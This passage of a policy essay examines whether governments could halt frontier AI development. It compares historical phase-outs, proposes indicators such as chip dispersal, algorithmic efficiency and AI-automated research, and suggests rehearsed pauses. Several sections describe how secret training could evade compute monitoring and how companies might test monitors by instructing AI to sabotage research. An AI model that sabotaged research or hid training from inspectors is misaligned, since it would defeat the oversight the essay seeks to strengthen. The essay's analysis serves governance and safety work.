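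Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the DNA of twin girls as embryos, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Dozens of countries prohibit the practice. Hardly any patients would lose a treatment they rely on because of these bans, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested instead.

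These examples support acting early, but less strongly than they seem to. Concorde never made much commercial sense, so Congress may have stopped the American version partly because that plane wasn't worth much either. A rival's lead in AI could matter far more than one in supersonic airliners.

AI as a whole is now too widely used to fit this group, but the next model has no users until a developer trains and releases it. Pausing only the training of new models would therefore be more like cancelling the supersonic airliner while ordinary jets kept flying than like removing lead from every car's fuel.

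### Testing the explanations

| Case | Dependence | First clear warning | Replacement | Who paid | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 90% of American petrol | 1922 | Other additives, better refining | Refiners and drivers | 2021, after 99 years |
| CFCs | Cooling, foam, aerosols, electronics | 1974 | New chemicals, water-based cleaning | Customers, and rich countries' aid | Nearly complete by 2011, after 37 years |
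| Nuclear power, Japan | About a quarter of electricity | Accidents abroad in 1979 and 1986 | Imported fuel, lower use | Electricity users | All off by 2012, 15 reactors since restarted |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Over a fifth of electricity | Protests in the mid-1970s | Renewables, coal, imports | Electricity users and taxpayers | 2023, after nearly 50 years |
| British slavery | Sugar worth 4% of national income | 1774 | Paid labour | Taxpayers, traders, consumers and the freed people | 1838, after 64 years |
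| Chemical weapons | Part of major arsenals | 1899 | Other weapons | Governments | 2023 for declared stocks, after 124 years |

The dates of the first warnings are debatable, but all these phase-outs took a long time, even if those dates are moved by a decade. The political decisions were sometimes much faster. A little over two years passed between the discovery of the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol, and less than four months between Fukushima and the German vote to phase out nuclear power. Carrying out the decisions was slow largely because people had to build, replace or destroy physical things. A company can stop a training run in a day, so a halt to AI need not take decades once governments agree on it.

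A cheap substitute helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Britain abolished slavery without an equally profitable replacement. Alcohol was available as a petrol additive throughout the 1920s, but the makers of leaded petrol dismissed it because they expected to earn more from lead. Whether powerful producers can profit from the substitute seems to matter a great deal. DuPont helped defend leaded petrol and later helped end CFCs, which suggests that it was responding more to a change in its commercial interests than to ethical concerns.

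Visible harm also has a mixed record of getting technologies phased out. The deaths of 1924 caused an outcry, but the victims were factory workers, and the companies could plausibly claim that ordinary motorists were safe. The ozone hole and Fukushima, by contrast, frightened people who had never worked near the source. Small AI accidents may not bring about a halt, because companies can describe them as failures of a particular test that will not affect customers.

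The ozone case is the best precedent for acting before most of the harm occurs. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, and long before most of the extra skin cancers they feared could have appeared. But they had measurements of the ozone layer, and there is no equally simple measurement of how close AI is to causing a catastrophe.

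Compensation can win over opponents, as it did in Britain in 1833. The American government spends about $7 trillion a year, and a payment equal to the same share of its budget would be about $2.8 trillion, more than three years of data-centre spending at the rate Furman estimates. The comparison exaggerates the burden on Britain, whose government was much smaller relative to its economy than America's is today. Compensation could also encourage companies to build more before a halt. If the investors in the earlier data-centre example expected the government to cover half their $8 billion loss, they would build whenever the chance of a pause was below 75%, instead of 37.5%.

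A ban is easier to enforce when there are few producers, and fewer than half a dozen companies dominated the market for CFC substitutes. But a small industry can also defend itself well, as Olson's theory predicts and the lead industry showed. Frontier AI also has few producers, and so far none of the leading ones has a business that would clearly do better under a halt, whereas DuPont expected to do better without CFCs.

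Verification mattered most where one country's restraint achieved little without everyone else's. A country that banned leaded petrol protected its own children whatever its neighbours did, but with CFCs countries had to rely on one another. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and the economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this threat helped persuade countries to join. Cheating was also easier to detect because scientists could measure CFCs in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of a banned CFC and later traced much of them to eastern China. The emissions fell again soon afterwards. Secret AI training leaves no trace in the air, so inspectors would need to find the chips.

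Leaded petrol most clearly supports the view that dependence determines whether a technology is phased out, because early alarm failed and lead declined once new cars could no longer use it. Japan's reactor restarts also support this view, though most of its reactors remain closed. Germany's exit from nuclear power is the best evidence that visible danger can overcome dependence. The CFC phase-out is slightly weaker evidence because industry helped it along. Slavery fits neither view well. Britain depended heavily on it and the danger to Britain was mostly a matter of faith, yet voters and politicians accepted heavy losses for decades.

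Research on technological decline offers a way to combine the two views. Turnheim and Geels (2012), in *Regime destabilisation as the flipside of energy transitions*, studied the British coal industry from 1913 to 1997. They found that outside economic and political pressure built up over many years, and that the industry weakened as its members gradually lost their commitment to it. DuPont went through something similar in about two years. Some AI leaders have called for a slower pace, which could be an early sign of weakening commitment, but their spending plans do not suggest this.

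### How far the comparison goes

Six cases are too few to settle the matter, and they were chosen with hindsight. Most are famous because the technology was phased out. Cigarettes are still sold in almost every country more than sixty years after doctors established that they cause lung cancer, and the world burns more fossil fuel than it did when governments first agreed to limit climate change. A list that included every harmful technology people have failed to give up would make a late halt look much less likely. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves warned in 1997 that climate policy would lack the favourable conditions of the ozone case, because the costs would fall on a few industries that could organise against it.

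These technologies were also easier to value than frontier AI. By 1985 refrigerators cooled by CFCs had little room left to improve, so customers knew roughly what they would lose. Each new AI model may offer something the previous one could not. A halt would therefore mean giving up benefits that nobody can describe with confidence, and it is hard to check what either salesmen or sceptics claim about them.

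### What could replace further AI progress

A substitute for CFCs had to keep food cold without destroying ozone. It is harder to say what a substitute for further AI progress would have to do, because people want different things from that progress.

For most users, better use of today's models could substitute for a new one. The hospital mainly needs accurate notes, and lower running costs or a well-designed connection to its records might help it more than a new model would. It is in a similar position to the refrigerator buyer, who paid slightly more for the replacement and otherwise hardly noticed the change. But a company that plans to replace its remaining staff with the next model has no such substitute.

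Patients waiting for a cure would need other ways to speed up medical research. The most obvious are specialised AI for drug discovery, which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow, and more money for ordinary laboratories and trials. Before a halt, researchers could compare how much specialised and general models contribute to new treatments. If most of the contribution came from specialised models, the medical argument against a pause would be much weaker.

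Armies want better AI largely because their rivals may get it, so reliable proof that the rivals have stopped would be their substitute. Inspectors provided roughly that kind of proof for chemical weapons. Investors are the hardest to satisfy, because they have paid for growth. A government could give at least some AI companies a reason to accept a halt by compensating investors or offering long contracts to run and maintain approved models.

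A closer equivalent of DuPont's new chemicals would be a way to build more capable AI that was known to be safe, but if developers had that, there would be little reason to halt. Governments considering a halt would be in a harder position than the negotiators in Montreal, because they would have to stop before the best substitute existed, partly to give researchers time to find it.

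## Indicators of whether the option to halt is closing

Governments have no equivalent for AI of the measurements of the ozone layer, and Barnett warns that no reliable indicator comes before a point of no return. Nobody knows how many scattered chips would be too many, what a model will be able to do until someone trains it, or how to measure whether a model could drive dangerous AI research by itself.

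Indicators can show a government whether it is getting closer to losing the option to halt, even if it doesn't know how close it is. They can also show which kind of difficulty is growing, and therefore what to do about it. For example, the government needs better tracking if chips are spreading to unknown places, and backups if hospitals can no longer work without AI.

The table's figures on AI research come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model.

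| Indicator | What it measures | Value and date | Which way it points | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI chips in large known data centres | How much computing power inspectors could find | The "vast majority" by performance, 2026 | Still favourable, but chips are spreading | The share can rise while the number of hidden chips grows |
| Algorithmic progress | How fast the computation needed for a given capability falls | By a factor of 3 to 60 a year, in estimates from 2024 to 2026 | Towards closing | Estimates depend on the benchmark and the size of the run |
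| Gap between open-weight and closed models | How soon anyone can download what a leading lab has built | One success in ten against six or seven, in a hacking test in July 2026 | A delay, not a barrier | A steady gap gives no protection once the trailing models are dangerous |
| AI research done by AI | Whether limits on training and on human researchers would still work | Anthropic's progress about twice as fast as before, Google's not significantly faster, October 2026 | Towards closing, at an uncertain speed | Companies choose what to measure and publish |
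| Spending committed to future training | What investors and suppliers could lose | Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments, mostly for computing, September 2026 | Towards a costlier halt | The total includes computing to serve customers, and some contracts may lapse |
| Critical and military services without a tested fallback | Disruption if a halt reached existing models | No known count; the Pentagon took over seven months to replace Claude in 2026 | Probably towards a costlier halt | Replacing one supplier is easier than losing them all |
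| Political spending | How hard companies are working to influence the rules | $7.5 million on lobbying by three companies, third quarter of 2026, up 61% in a year | Towards stronger opposition | Companies may spend more because they are losing |
| Support for a halt when its costs are named | Voters' readiness to accept losses | About 30% chose a stop in September 2026, when asked only about pace | Unclear | People may react differently to a real loss |

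### Chips and downloadable models

Barnett reports that most AI chips are in American data centres but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. The share of chips in large known sites is a poor guide to the danger, because a secret training run needs a certain number of chips however many exist worldwide. Suppose there are 10 million AI chips and 95% are in known sites, which leaves 500,000 elsewhere. If two years later there are 30 million and the share has risen to 97%, 900,000 are elsewhere. That is enough for 90 training runs of 10,000 chips each, up from 50, even though the indicator has improved.

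The share also leaves out chips that nobody has counted, such as smuggled ones. Publishing the number of missing chips would be more useful. This is the number the factories have made minus the number that inspectors can locate or know to be scrapped. Governments could estimate it fairly well for new chips, since so few factories make high-end ones, but it would be much harder for chips already sold.

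The gap between open-weight and closed models is most useful when measured in months. If open-weight models trail by six months, anyone will be able to download a dangerous model about six months after the first closed one appears, unless governments prevent its release. A two-year negotiation that began when the closed model appeared would finish 18 months too late. Shortening the gap to three months would make this only slightly worse. A law against releasing dangerous models would do more to keep a halt possible than widening the gap would.

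The July hacking test results can't be converted precisely into a lag in months, and an open-weight model may be close behind at mathematics but far behind at hacking. Comparisons also usually cover only public models. If a lab's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, a model six months behind the public one is nine months behind the frontier.

### How soon a large training run would fit on 100 chips

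Suppose that training a certain model takes 100,000 chips today, and that the computation needed falls by a factor of f each year. If the run lasts equally long, after t years it needs 100,000 / f^t chips. It therefore fits on 100 chips when

f^t = 1,000, or t = ln 1,000 / ln f

This takes 6.3 years if f is 3, the low end of the published estimates, and 1.7 years if f is 60, the high end.

| The same run fits on | Computation falls 3 times a year | Computation falls 60 times a year |
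|---|---|---|
| 100 chips | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 16 chips, the most the draft treaty would leave unregistered | 8.0 years | 2.1 years |
| 1 chip | 10.5 years | 2.8 years |

Barnett thinks controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. If governments spent two years negotiating a treaty, large sites would still be the main concern for years afterward at the low estimate, but at the high estimate the training run would fit on 100 chips before the talks ended.

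Secret developers could also use a quarter as many chips by letting the run take four times as long. In that case, 100 chips would be enough after about 5 years at the low estimate or 16 months at the high one. However, developers can already train the model in the example. If the first dangerous model would need ten times as much computation with today's methods, it would be 8.4 years or 27 months before 100 chips were enough to train it.

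The estimates vary so widely partly because efficiency is hard to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing, from year to year, how much computation a model needs to reach a fixed test score. It warns that this does not separate better algorithms from better data or from the effect of larger training runs.

Some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a run of 10^15 operations, but 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Estimates based on progress at the largest sites may therefore overstate how quickly the same training could move to 100 chips. This makes the high estimate less reliable than the low one here, but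 a government that relied on the low one would take a considerable risk.

The rate could also change. If AI made algorithmic progress twice as fast before the halt, a factor of 3 a year would become a factor of 9, and the 6.3 years would shrink to a little over three.

### Measuring how much AI research AI does

Barnett would enforce limits on research partly by tracking the fairly small number of people who can advance frontier AI and interviewing them about their work. If AI can do that work, inspectors learn much less from interviews and have to watch what existing models are doing.

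Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of how far this has gone:

- Five come from experiments. They include AI's performance on research tasks, alone and with people, and the computation needed to reach a given score.
- Two come from surveys, which ask staff how much faster AI makes them and what part it plays in major decisions.
- Three come from daily work. Companies would record how researchers spend their time, how many defects turn up in AI's work, and how often AI tries to sabotage or deceive.
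- Four describe the organisation: the number of researchers and their output, how the company divides its computing power, the share of research spending that goes on computing, and what AI may do without approval.

Several of these indicators measure what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much human understanding and control the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work than people can check, or narrow it by giving them better tools to do so. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. For example, more AI involvement in major decisions would be more worrying if defects were also rising.

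Even a sensible measure can be falsely reassuring. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable shortly before full automation, because people do the remaining tasks that slow everything else down. A company that is still hiring researchers may therefore be closer to automating them than it seems.

Google DeepMind's October figures, reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), correspond roughly to some of these measures. The computing power data is from November.

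| Measure | What a change could show | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | AI is speeding up its own development | An internal capability index rose at a steady rate |
| How researchers spend their time | People are moving from doing the work to checking it | AI wrote most production code |
| What AI does without human involvement | People have less control over the research | A human steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes |
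| How the company divides its computing power | More of it goes to AI that does research | AI agents control a share that the company has not disclosed |

Google concluded that AI had automated some parts of its research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. This could be true even if AI wrote most of the code. Suppose a research project takes ten days, two for writing code and eight for choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. If AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take eight days, making research only 1.25 times as fast. If AI then removed another six days of work, the project would take two days, and research would be five times as fast. Removing one more day would make it ten times as fast. Research can therefore speed up suddenly even when automation increases steadily, unless a shortage of chips limits it.

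METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

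METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. By that guess, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. But METR's evidence comes mostly from well-specified tasks, which do not include choosing what to research.

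Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers. That concern is legitimate, and even somewhat reassuring for safety, but the redactions leave governments and voters dependent on METR's judgement.

Google's position has also become less clear. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality and pace of the lab's recent releases (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Days earlier, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) had described agents that choose experiments, manage budgets and run the work, although Kavukcuoglu thought full self-improvement was still far away. The lab may have changed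 quickly after October, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using a looser standard than the safety report. Outsiders could more easily tell which explanation is right if Google published the agents' share of its computing power every quarter.

Experts also disagree about what such figures mean. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop, found that some observers saw the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The speed of progress is a better test of these two views. If AI takes over more of the work every quarter and progress doesn't accelerate, the second group is probably right.

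### Warnings that nobody acts on

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Both versions were defensible, but a legislator who read only the public one could easily have thought the company was further from doubling its research speed than it was.

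Anthropic also has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. This supports Barnett's warning, since even people with unusual access could not say afterwards whether the models had crossed the company's own threshold.

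*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls several of Chan and colleagues' measures lagging proxies and asks what value would indicate too much risk. Anthropic has published figures on its developers' productivity and on its ability to oversee AI agents, but has not proposed values that would trigger limits. Without such values, people will argue each time about whether a new figure is high enough to matter.

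A government should set a lower threshold for acting if it could not recover from missing the warning. Suppose acting early costs $1 billion. If a missed warning would cost $2 billion to put right, acting early is worthwhile when the chance of needing it is above 50%. If the damage would be permanent and equivalent to a $20 billion loss, acting early is worthwhile when that chance is above 5%.

By Barnett's ratings, the spread of better training methods and the release of dangerous models are permanent. Widely distributed chips are hard to collect, though a government could still stop further sales. A company can take AI agents off research work, but it can't make them unlearn how to do it or withdraw the methods they have already found. By contrast, contracts expire, hospitals can build backups, and elections can reduce the industry's influence. A government can therefore more safely wait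 for clear evidence about lobbying than about algorithms.

### Why one combined index would mislead

Chip locations, training methods, open-weight models and automated research affect whether a government could enforce a halt. Polls and political spending help indicate whether it would try. Money already committed to AI and the lack of fallbacks affect the losses it would have to accept. An index that averaged all of these would be easy to report but could show a halt becoming easier when it is becoming harder, or the reverse.

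A halt requires a government that both wants one and can enforce it, so averaging the chances of each can mislead. Suppose that in one country there is an 80% chance that the government will want a halt and a 5% chance that it could enforce one, while in another both chances are 40%. The first country has a slightly higher average, 42.5% compared with 40%. But if the two chances are independent, a halt has a 4% chance in the first country and a 16% chance in the second. The first country needs inspectors and better monitoring devices, while the second also needs political support.

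An average would also hide single events. If somebody released a catastrophically dangerous model in the same month that polls moved sharply in favour of a halt, the index might not change. Multiplying the chances would be better than averaging them, but nobody can estimate them well enough for the result to be very useful. A government would do better to publish the indicators separately and pay most attention to the weakest one.

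### A rehearsed pause

A government could also test its ability to halt directly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that governments might establish the capability for a coordinated halt in advance, and a rehearsal would show whether that capability works outside a plan. For one week, the leading developers would stop every training run above an agreed size, save their progress and keep serving customers. The government would record:

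1. how many hours passed between the order and the end of the last covered run;
2. how much longer inspectors needed to confirm it;
3. how many chips the inspectors could not account for;
4. which services failed, and how long each took to restore.

Leaving 100,000 chips idle for a week would have a modest cost. If they would otherwise rent for $2 an hour each, the lost rent would be $33.6 million, less than five hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Delayed work would add to this.

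A separate exercise could test the fallbacks that a halt on use would require. A hospital ward might go a day without AI, with staff ready to switch it back on if patients were at risk. A bank could check whether its engineers can repair a payment system without AI agents. The June ban on two Anthropic models unintentionally served as a fairly mild exercise of this kind.

A week-long rehearsal of a halt has limits. Companies that know the date can finish important runs beforehand, so the government should choose the starting hour at random within an agreed month. A week is also too short to show how investors would react to a pause of several years, or whether algorithms would keep improving. The developers most likely to defy a real order would probably not volunteer, so a successful rehearsal would show that cooperative companies can stop, which is worth knowing but is the easier part of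 the problem.

Detecting cheating is the harder problem, and an international rehearsal could test part of it. Chan and colleagues propose that companies tell an AI to sabotage research and see how often their monitors catch it. Governments could similarly start forbidden training runs in secret at some sites and count how many the other side's inspectors find.

The share of planted runs that inspectors find could decide whether an agreement is worth keeping. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing would cheat. If inspectors find nine out of ten planted runs and never raise a false alarm, a later inspection that finds nothing lowers that chance to about 6%. If they find only half, the chance falls only to 25%. In the earlier example of two rival countries, each should hold back only if it puts the other's chance of cheating below 16%. To bring Washington's estimate below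 that threshold, inspectors would have to find more than about 71% of the planted runs.
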